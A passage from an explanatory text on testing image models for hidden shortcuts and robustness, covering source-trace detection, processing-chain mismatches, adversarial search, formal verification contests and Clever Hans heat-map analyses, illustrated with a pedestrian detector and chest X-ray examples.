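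*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training reduced this weakness in the embeddings, raising the index of every model tested, many to nearly 0.9. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.470 to 0.836 without a substantial loss of information about the tissue. A hospital would still need to test the finished classifier, because the classifier can use even a small remaining trace of the source if the source predicts the diagnosis well.

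### When the deployed system processes images differently

The software between the camera and the network can leave traces too. A decoder turns a compressed file into a grid of pixels, and some decoders take shortcuts to save time. Another program then resizes the grid, using one of several methods to estimate pixel values that weren't in the original. The production hardware may also store colours in another format or calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. A person would rarely see any difference in the picture.

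*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark from the company SenseTime and two universities, measures the effect of these differences by training each model with one set of tools and testing it with others. The table shows the losses for a ResNet-50 classifier, from a baseline accuracy of 76.39%, and a Faster R-CNN detector, from a baseline average precision of 37.36. The decoder and resizing rows are averages over several alternatives.

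| What differs from training | Classifier: points of accuracy lost | Detector: points of average precision lost |
|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Treatment of image edges when the network shrinks its grid | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Method for enlarging the network's internal grids | Not applicable | 1.66 |
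| Rule for calculating the final boxes | Not applicable | 2.39 |
| All of these together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The detector lost 29% of its score with the same weights and photographs. Colour conversion barely affected it. Results for one model don't carry over to another. The decoder affected the classifier but not the detector, and a tiny network designed for microcontrollers lost 9.97 points of accuracy.

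Switching to 16-bit numbers did not harm the ResNet-50 classifier, but *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports that it broke newer vision foundation models on a small device. Some values inside these models are extremely large, and keeping 32-bit numbers in the affected part of the network fixed the problem. A manufacturer that replaces an older network with a foundation model therefore can't reuse its old evidence about numerical precision.

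An average loss can also understate how many outputs change. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14–17% of images received different classifications on different mobile devices, partly because of compression and the phones' image processing. Some of those changes may have turned a wrong classification into a right one.

*SysNoise* can't measure the effect of a different lens, because it starts from finished image files.

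### Holding out whole sources

A team can test whether a model depends on its sources by training it without images from one source, testing it on that source, and repeating this for each of the others. For the example detector, a source could be one of the cars that collected the photographs. If each car drove in only one city, a poor result could come from either the car or the city, so it helps to have each car collect data in several cities.

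This check detects reliance on any trace that differs between sources, including one nobody has thought of. In the hospital example, a model trained only on North's images would have data from just one scanner, so it couldn't learn to tell scanners apart. It would have to use the lungs or label everyone sick, and its AUC at South would show which.

The check misses traces that all the sources share. If every car had the same sensor, Detector B's team could have held out one car after another without finding anything. The results also come from models trained without one of the sources, while the manufacturer will probably want to train its final model on all of them. It can test that final model on a source it has permanently kept out of training.

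The sample size is the number of sources, however many images each supplies. If the detector works on all ten held-out cars, chosen at random from the fleet, it could still fail on up to 26% of the fleet at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Training should also be repeated with different random seeds. Across five copies of Akhtar's tuberculosis network that differed only in their seed, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 on the original collection but 0.075 on one of the outside collections.

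A model can do well on data from an outside source and still rely on irrelevant features. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays passed through the body, about as well in new hospitals as in the old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and pass the external test. They concluded that less than half of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

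A bad result is hard to interpret because too much changes at once. Zech's Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's were too ill to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's positive labels also included cases where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Even the choice of comparison patients can cause a large drop in measured performance. Akhtar and colleagues kept the same 200 tuberculosis images and replaced 800 healthy people with 800 people who had other illnesses, all from one collection. MedSigLIP's AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.647. A team that also switched hospitals could easily have blamed the scanner for the drop. Matching the patients and labelling rules across sources makes the result much easier to interpret.

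### Training a classifier to guess the source

A team can also train a separate classifier to predict the source of each image, and test it on images it hasn't seen. The images don't need diagnosis or pedestrian labels. The classifier can take either the image or the model's embedding of it as input. Using the embedding shows whether the trace is still present inside the model.

A simple classifier can usually identify the source of an image from a model's embedding of it. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that such a classifier identified the scanner's maker, out of 15, for 85.7% of chest X-rays, and the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%. The baseline for each figure is the share of images from the most common source. If one maker had supplied 85% of the images, always naming that maker would have been almost as accurate.

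Cropping out an obvious marker may not help much. In the average NIH X-ray, 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough for Zech's hospital classifier to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The classifier may also succeed by recognising real content. If one car photographed Munich and another photographed Hamburg, it can distinguish their images by the buildings rather than by traces of the cameras. Photographs of the same streets from both cars would separate the effect of the cameras from that of the buildings. The frames from each drive also need to be all in the training set or all in the test set, or the classifier can memorise the drive.

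High accuracy shows that the information is available, but not that the pedestrian detector uses it. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) could recover the folder an X-ray came from, but they don't treat this as proof that the folder corresponds to a hospital or that the models rely on the information. Methods that removed this information also reduced the models' accuracy, and the method that removed the most reduced accuracy the most. The lost accuracy could mean that removing the source information also removed useful information, or that the models had been relying on the source.

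If a classifier can't guess the source, that is reassuring but not conclusive, since a stronger classifier might succeed. If it can, the team can check whether the sources differ in how often the label is positive. If they do, training rewarded the model for relying on the source. To find out whether the model learned to do so, the team can compare the AUC within each source with the combined AUC, or give an image the trace of another source and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. If the sources have equal rates, the model is less likely to rely on the source, but Detector B shows that this can still happen by accident.

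*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more targeted version. Each "detective" is a classifier that can recognise only one kind of trace, such as a difference in sharpness. If it can separate the positive X-rays in a data set from the negative ones better than chance, that trace varies with the label. The paper reports sharpness and contrast traces in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but neither in three data sets that medical professionals curated. The method misses any trace for which nobody has built a detective.

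### Replaying test data through the deployed chain

Once the production system exists, engineers can send the stored test files through its software and hardware and compare the results with the original results. The photographs and labels stay the same, so any change must come from the processing or from random variation, which engineers can measure by running the original chain a second time.

*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) shows how much error image processing can cause. It tested models trained on hospital ultrasound scans on images from a cheap handheld probe. When the software squeezed each image into the required shape, the average error was 49.45 mm, and the models measured every head as too small. When the software instead added borders to preserve the proportions, the error for the same models and images was 16.59 mm. Without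 this comparison, a team might have blamed the probe for the whole 49 mm. Even with the best processing, the error was 6.9 times as large as on hospital scans.

Replay can't test anything that happened before the file was saved, such as a change of lens or sensor. If the collection car stored only compressed images, replay can't undo the compression either. To test those differences, engineers need to mount both cameras side by side and photograph the same scenes. Replaying files one at a time may also miss faults that occur only in a moving car, such as a buffer that delivers frames late.

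As with the language models, gains can offset losses in the overall score, so the team should count each separately and look at the pedestrians that the detector no longer finds.

### Comparing the chains stage by stage

When the replay changes the results, engineers can find the cause by saving the image after each stage of both chains and looking for the first stage where the two versions differ. This quickly finds mistakes such as swapped colour channels. It is a poor guide to how much harm a difference does, because a network may tolerate large changes in the pixels and fail on small ones.

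They can measure the harm by starting from the training chain, replacing one stage at a time with its production version, and recording the model's score after each replacement. They also need to test combinations. For the ResNet-50 classifier in *SysNoise*, using 8-bit numbers lowered the score by 0.06 points on its own but by 1.09 points when added to the other differences, so a team that tested each stage separately would have dismissed it. Neither comparison reveals a fault that both chains share, because their outputs will agree.

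The best fix is often to process data in production exactly as it was processed in training. If the hardware doesn't allow this, the team can train the model on data processed in several ways. A ResNet-50 classifier trained with one resizing method had an accuracy of 76.6% with that method but only 72.1% with the worst alternative. In *SysNoise*, choosing the method at random for each round of training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% across all six methods tested. General-purpose remedies were less reliable. Training on adversarial examples often worsened the accuracy losses from decoding and resizing.

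## Searching for failures near an input, and proving there are none

The tests so far all use particular changes, such as another wall, an extra sentence or a different decoder. An engineer can also take one image and ask whether any change up to a given size would make the model fail. A search can find such a change, but only a proof can show that none exists. This approach is attractive to a team with a problem like Detector B's because nobody has to think of the feature first, but it only works for small changes.

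### What it means to be robust around one input

A model M is locally robust at an input x, for changes of size up to ε, if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is some measure of distance between inputs. The output at x also has to be right, or the model is just reliably wrong. For the pedestrian detector, "the same output" would mean a matching box with edges within ten pixels.

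A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Researchers mostly use three distances between such images:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can disagree about which of two altered images is closer to the original. Suppose one copy of an image has every value raised by one brightness level, which is 1/255 or about 0.004, and another has a single value changed from 0 to 1. The first copy is 0.004 away from the original by ℓ∞ and 1.5 away by ℓ2. The second is 1 away by both, so it is farther than the first by ℓ∞ but closer by ℓ2. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little without the distance used and the size of the change allowed.

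*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023), which concerns aircraft, points out that a certifier would want global robustness, meaning stable outputs around every possible input. No useful detector can be globally robust in the literal sense. If a pedestrian gradually fades into a picture of an empty street, the detector's answer has to change somewhere, and the images on either side of that point are almost identical. The realistic aim is local robustness around the images that matter, which someone has to choose.

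### Why random noise rarely finds the nearest failure

Suppose an engineer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value in a photograph of the woman at the kerb, and the detector finds her in 99% of the noisy copies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why this result shouldn't reassure the engineer, even though noise this strong is easy to see.

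They start with a simple model in which a flat boundary separates the images that the detector gets right from those it gets wrong. The noise pushes the image in 150,528 directions at once, but only the push straight towards the boundary matters, and that push is a single random number with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is a distance d away, the failure rate μ is the probability that the push exceeds d:

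μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest failure is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23.

The noisy copies are much further away, because small pushes in so many directions add up. With n values, a typical copy lies at a distance of

σ × √n = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39

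The nearest failure is about 170 times closer to the input than the copies the engineer tested. Testing with weaker noise won't find it either. If she reduces the noise until a typical copy is 0.23 from the input, a copy would fail only if the noise moved it 388 standard deviations towards the boundary, which will never happen.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary prediction on several image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest failure. The prediction was close for most images, though it can be well off for a single image. For a picture of a panda, the noise results suggested that one particular wrong answer was about 0.25 away, and a search found it at 0.19. A search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024.

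They also show that, for a boundary of any shape, if 1% of the noisy copies fail, at least half lie within 0.23 of a failure. This follows from a theorem about the normal distribution, under which a flat boundary keeps failures as far away as possible. The result applies to the noisy copies, not the original photograph. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already derived a similar link between error rate and the average distance to the nearest error for a simple artificial data set.

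Noise tests are still worth running because they take little compute. A 1% failure rate in noise strongly suggests that there are failures much closer to the original input, and the engineer can estimate how close before searching for them.

### Searching with gradients

Training a network involves calculating how its error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation works for the input values. To look for a nearby failure, a program repeatedly changes every value a little in the direction that increases the error, moving the image back within the allowed distance of the original if it has gone too far. The usual version of this search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It can get stuck, so engineers restart it from many random points. If the boundary where the model's answer changes were flat, the first step could move toward it, whereas random noise almost never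 points in the right direction.

A failure found this way is very strong evidence, because anyone can run the model on the changed image and see the wrong output. If the image meets the assumptions of the safety contract, the failure breaches the strict version of that contract. The search doesn't show how often such images occur or whether anyone would use them to attack the system.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. Suppose the team adds a step that rounds every pixel value before the image reaches the network. Most tiny changes to the input now have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow, but the failures are still there. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has misled many of them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2020 re-evaluation of more than 50 defended models using AutoAttack, a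 stronger combination of searches. Accuracy was lower than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. A later family of defences used image generators to clean up each input, but it failed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the defence's random choices often enough.

Ford and colleagues suggest testing defences in random noise as a sanity check. If a defence really moves failures further from an input, the model should also make fewer errors in noise. They tried this on several published defences for ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had already broken, including rounding and image compression. None did better in noise. The check isn't perfect, because one network for handwritten digits became more robust to small changes without improving in noise.

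A search can also fail when nothing masks the gradient. In the 2026 round of a yearly contest between programs that check neural networks, one set of 60 tasks included failures that the designers had hidden from PGD. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches with PGD, found none of them. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found failures in 45 of the tasks. These networks were built to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often ordinarily trained networks have failures this hard to find.

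If a search finds no failures around 1,000 independently drawn images, the earlier 3/n rule implies, with 95% confidence, that the same search would find one around at most 0.3% of similar images. The rule doesn't bound the share of images that have a failure nearby, since the search can miss failures.

### Proving that there are none

A proof has to cover every input in the region at once, so verification tools calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. A tiny network shows how this works. Its original input is x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and each value may change by up to 0.1:

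h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.3)

margin = h₁ − h₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network's answer is correct when the margin is positive. At the original input, the margin is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the answer is correct.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

1. x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6].
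2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
3. x₁ + x₂ − 1.3 is at least 0 and at most 0.4, so h₂ lies in [0, 0.4].
4. The margin is at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

This is inconclusive, because a negative lower bound is compatible with a failure but doesn't prove there is one. No input produces a margin of −0.1, which would require h₁ to be 0.3 and h₂ to be 0.4 at the same time. The first requires x₁ to be 0.9 and the second requires it to be 1.1. The bound is too low because the calculation treats the two units' intervals as independent, although both units depend on the same x₁.

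Tighter methods carry formulas through the network as well as ranges. Neither ReLU receives a negative number anywhere in this region, so both can be dropped:

margin = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1.3) = 1.3 − 2x₂

x₁ cancels, and since x₂ is at most 0.6, the margin is at least 0.1. That is the true minimum, and it proves the network robust in this region.

The formulas stop being exact when a ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others. Suppose each value may change by 0.14 instead. Now z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.3 lies between −0.08 and 0.48, and h₂ has a bend in it at zero. The tool replaces the bend with a straight line that is never below it:

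h₂ ≤ (0.48 / 0.56) × (z + 0.08)

With this line, the margin is at least −0.02, which is again inconclusive, so the tool splits the region in two. Where z is positive, the margin is 1.3 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.02. Where z is zero or negative, h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.22. The margin is positive in both parts, which completes the proof.

| Method | Lower bound, changes up to 0.10 | Lower bound, changes up to 0.14 |
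|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.10 | −0.26 |
| Linear formulas | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Linear formulas with splitting | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| True minimum | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the values may change by 0.2, no method can prove that there are no failures, because the network fails at x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.7, where the margin is −0.1.

Splitting can take a lot of computation, because each ReLU that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, and a large network can have many thousands of them. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and nobody has found such methods. One set of contest tasks illustrates this connection by turning logic puzzles into small networks, each of which has a "failure" exactly when its puzzle has a solution. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases,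 and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Four of the tools in the contest solved all 100 of these puzzles, some with as many as 100 variables.

### A guarantee from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, by changing which model the guarantee is about. Cohen and colleagues established the method in 2019. Take a classifier that only answers whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. The smoothed version adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

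R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise of 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.99 for p, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

This is Ford's formula, which estimates the distance to an ordinary network's nearest failure by treating the boundary as flat. For a smoothed network, a flat boundary is the worst case, so no failure can be closer than this distance.

The engineer can only estimate p by sampling. She needs about 690 noisy copies, all with the same answer, to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. More copies raise the radius slowly. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius only reaches about 0.95.

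A radius of 0.58 is also small. Raising every value in a 224 by 224 image by one brightness level moves the image a distance of 1.5, well outside the guarantee. Adding more noise would increase the radius but lower accuracy. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, not the original network, so the car would have to run the network on many noisy copies of every image, several times a second.

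### How large a network the tools can handle

In the 2026 contest, 13 tools worked on 30 sets of tasks, up from 25 sets in the previous round, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear formulas with splitting, won both times. These are some of its 2026 results on image classifiers:

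| Network | Weights and other parameters | Tasks | Proved robust | Failure found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

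The largest network was the only one with every task solved, so size alone does not reliably predict difficulty. The VGG-16 tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. In the transformer tasks, each image value could change by only 1/255. But the transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a ReLU network, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer tasks, had removed those that a simple method could solve.

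The traffic-sign row illustrates what an ordinary test misses. The three networks classified between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. The tasks used three images per network and five sizes of change, and no tool proved robustness in any of the tasks.

The closest match to a pedestrian detector was a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO that took images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 tasks. Each proof guaranteed that at least one box would still identify the object with enough confidence, which is looser than a limit of ten pixels on each edge. A car's camera also produces far larger images.

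For robust accuracy on standard collections of pictures, Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose training was designed to make proofs easier. Each figure comes from 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each:

| Data and largest change to any value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved right and robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
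| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy must be between 35.5% and 36.8%, because verification timed out on so few images. At 2/255, the wide network scores lower than the standard one, but this may only be because it is harder to verify. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network.

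Networks with these guarantees are less accurate on ordinary images. Normal training gets about 95% on CIFAR-10, so a manufacturer that wanted proofs at 8/255 would lose nearly 40 points. Networks trained to resist attacks, without regard to proof, have both higher ordinary accuracy and higher measured robustness. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported robustness of about 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but that is the share of images on which a strong search found no error, and a stronger search might find some.

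### Whether the proof itself is right

Verification tools can have bugs too. In the main part of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a failure without a valid example. One newcomer made 955 such errors, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its examples, while α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

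A false alarm does little damage, because anyone can run the network on the supposed failure, but a false proof is dangerous and hard to notice. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, including the 77 that the winner couldn't solve. ACT may have had a better method for these tasks, but it solved only a quarter of those on the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The α,β-CROWN team had also left out almost every transformer task with a known failure when it put the set together, so a false proof would probably not have been penalized. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would settle cases like this. Until then, a team that relies on a proof in an assurance case should at least confirm it with a second tool and try both tools on networks with known failures.

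The proof also has to be about the network that runs in the car. Many tools treat arithmetic as exact, but real hardware rounds results. A proof about a network with 32-bit numbers doesn't automatically cover the 8-bit version that the manufacturer installs.

### What a proof around chosen images is worth

Burton and colleagues assessed whether an early method of this kind, published by Huang and colleagues in 2017, could provide evidence for a safety argument. The method searches a region around an image exhaustively, using the network's internal layers, to show that no change within the region causes a misclassification. They accepted that the analysis is sound within that region, but it covers only regions around specific images, so the results depend heavily on which images someone picks. They also found it unclear how the measurements relate to performance in use or how to extrapolate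 them to the whole range of inputs.

This assessment still holds, even though the tools have improved a lot since then. Faster proofs let researchers check more images and larger networks, but each proof still covers only a small region around one image. Consecutive frames from a moving car will differ by far more than 2/255 at many pixels, so almost no image captured on the road falls inside a region that anyone has checked.

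A team can partly solve the extrapolation problem by estimating, from a random sample, the share of images around which the detector is robust. If the tool proves robustness around 950 of 1,000 randomly drawn images, the share for similar images is probably at least about 93%. The estimate applies on the road only if the sample matches the images the detector sees there, a condition that ordinary test sets also have trouble meeting.

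Proofs partly relax that condition because they can cover a change that nobody on the team has heard of. Suppose the unfamiliar noise pattern that defeats Detector B changes no pixel value by more than two brightness levels. Then a proof at 2/255 around an ordinary test image also covers that image with the pattern added. The tool could not produce such a proof for the 40% of images on which the pattern makes B fail, and a good search would find failures near those images.

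Detector A would probably do badly too. Ordinary training tends to leave failures this close to most images, so the search would find many for both detectors, and the results would give no reason to suspect the sensor. A proof that there are no failures nearby is strong evidence that a detector doesn't depend on faint traces, but the lack of a proof is hard to interpret.

This kind of proof doesn't help with the wall behind the woman. A different wall changes thousands of values by large amounts, and a region big enough to include it would also include pictures with no woman in them. Gariel and colleagues note that many properties a certifier might want, such as good performance in any weather, are difficult or impossible to specify formally. Researchers have tried to get around this by describing the change in other terms. One set of contest tasks covers camera movements, but only of around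 a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network attached to the classifier generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to determine whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. The proof then covers only the digits the generator can produce, which may not match how people slant theirs.

Many teams will settle for perturbation tests instead of formal proof. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from a French industrial research programme that makes formal proof optional, because some models are too complex for it or lack a formal specification. The procedure's robustness requirement sets the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour for a given strength of perturbation. If the model narrowly misses the requirement, the engineer reduces the strength until the model passes, which shows how much perturbation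 it can tolerate.

### Whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to real ones

Searches, proofs and most perturbation tests use changes that a computer made. A manufacturer cares about fog, dirty lenses and new sensors.

Ford and colleagues showed that robustness doesn't even carry over reliably from one artificial change to another. They trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy pictures, which raised its accuracy on pictures with random noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy in simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and at altered contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against worst-case small changes got 55.3% right at the most severe contrast setting, compared with 85.7% for an ordinarily trained one.

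Even the improvement in noise was fragile. Saving the noisy pictures as compressed image files, a change that people can hardly see, cut the noise-trained classifier's advantage over the ordinary one from 27 points to less than 4, with 40.3% right against 36.6%.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, comparing artificial changes to images with differences that arise naturally between collections of photographs. Robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, and most techniques for improving robustness didn't help with natural changes. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it still left a large gap in performance.

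Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They found that some techniques that helped with artificially blurred pictures also helped with naturally blurry photographs, and that artificial changes to the training data could improve robustness to some natural shifts.

These findings fit together if transfer depends on how closely the artificial change resembles the real one. Artificial blur looks a lot like real blur, but there is no particular reason why training on it should help with a new city or an unusual camera angle, which look nothing like blur. Miller's experiments are consistent with this, since noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave a far more predictable loss of accuracy than plain random noise.

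Without settling the general question, a team can check whether simulated dirt on the lens is a fair substitute for real dirt when testing its own detector. It can score several versions of the detector on simulated dirt and then on a few hundred photographs taken through a lens that is actually dirty. If the versions that do well on one do badly on the other, the simulated results are not evidence of how the detector handles a dirty lens, however many images were used to produce them.

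## Looking inside the model for what it relies on

Detector B passed a test of 10,000 images because they all had the same sensor noise, but its dependence on that noise was present in its weights. In principle, an engineer could find the dependence by examining the network's internal calculations, without any images from another sensor. Internal evidence is useful mainly because it may show a dependence that none of the available test inputs exposes. Burton treats it as evidence about a model's weaknesses, separate from direct measurements of the failure rate.

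In practice, most methods for looking inside a network still run it on images, so what they can find depends on those images too.

### The 2019 feature-map experiment

Burton and colleagues looked inside a SqueezeNet they had trained to find pedestrians in CityPersons, a collection of street photographs. This kind of network passes many small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later filters do the same to the earlier maps.

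They searched for maps that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. A map counted as active if its average value in the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole map:

(1/n_low) × Σ a(p) over the lower part of the box > (1/n_all) × Σ a(p) over the whole map

Here a(p) is the map's value at position p, and n_low and n_all are the numbers of positions in each area. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian and repeated the calculation. The test data were 383 images from Munich.

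| Layer and channel | Active with the lower body visible | Active with the lower body covered |
|---|---|---|
| fire6/expand3x3, channel 72 | 84.63% | 5.0% |
| fire6/concat, channel 264 | 84.63% | 25.0% |
| fire8/concat, channel 20 | 85.3% | 18.33% |

The other seven maps they list behaved similarly. The top two rows probably show the same map. In SqueezeNet's standard design, this "concat" layer puts the outputs of two smaller layers side by side, with 192 channels from each, so its channel 264 is channel 72 of the expand3x3 layer. The only difference may be whether the software had already turned negative values into zeros. The two rows agree when the body is visible but differ by 20 points when it is covered, so the fall is large in both, but its exact size depends on how they measured it.

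An ordinary test score wouldn't have revealed that these maps respond to legs. Burton and colleagues give "undue focus on lower body" as an example of a problem that test data can miss, but the experiment doesn't establish that the focus is undue. Even in a good detector, a map that responds to legs would stop responding when the legs are covered. In their example photograph, the network still found a woman whose lower half they had covered, and they don't report how many pedestrians it stopped detecting overall.

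People's legs are also routinely hidden in city traffic, so an engineer could have measured this weakness without looking inside the model, by using a test set with enough partly hidden people.

### Heat maps, and sorting them into groups

A heat map shows how much each pixel contributed to one particular output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, calculated theirs with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's score for a class and works backwards, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed into it, until the pixels account for the whole score:

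Σ R_p = f(x)

where f(x) is the score for image x and R_p is the share of pixel p. If the score for "horse" is 10 and the pixels in one corner account for 7 of it, the model is relying mostly on that corner.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models that both did very well on a standard collection of photographs. For horses, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. The heat maps for the other model, an older type of classifier, highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed before. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was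 picking up cues from its questioner.

Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a program that calculates a heat map for every image in a class and groups similar maps. A person then looks at each group. The horse pictures fell into four groups, and in two of them the model recognised the pictures by the tag.

The grouping also revealed a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

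A person still has to decide which groups are a problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) formalizes part of this decision with statistical tests to accept or reject a suspected shortcut across a whole data set. Grouping also works only if the model treats some images differently from others. Detector B may rely on the sensor noise in every test image, and then no group would stand out.

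### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many current models start from a foundation model that learned without labels for the final task, so one bad habit can spread to everything built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such habits. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They extended heat maps to show why a model treats two images as similar, or one image as abnormal, and then checked what they found by changing the data:

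| Model and task | What the heat maps highlighted | Change to the data | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, telling types of truck apart | A logo in the corner of garbage truck pictures | Add the logo to every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Barlow Twins, telling types of fish apart | People in the picture | Keep only pictures with people, and rebalance the classes | 83.1% | 75.6% |
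| D2Neighbors, finding factory defects | Fine detail, including in the background | Resize the images with a smoother method | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The scores in the last row are F1 scores, which account for both missed defects and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. For two of the models, Kauffmann and colleagues also removed the cause. After they deleted the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, CLIP scored 85.0% even with the logo on every picture. After they slightly blurred the input to the defect finder, the defect finder scored 0.93 with the smoother resizing.

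The defect finder is the closest of these to Detector B. It compares each product with pictures of good ones and flags any that differ too much. All the original images had gone through the same crude resizing, which left fine pixel-level detail, so the test couldn't show that the model depended on that detail, though the heat maps suggested it did. Although the smoother resizing improved the pictures, it raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%.

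In this real example, internal evidence showed a dependence before any test input had triggered it. It was an easy case, though, because the model is a simple distance formula rather than a deep network. An ordinary heat map showed some unexplained relevance in the background, but the cause became clear only when the researchers thought to separate coarse detail from fine detail.

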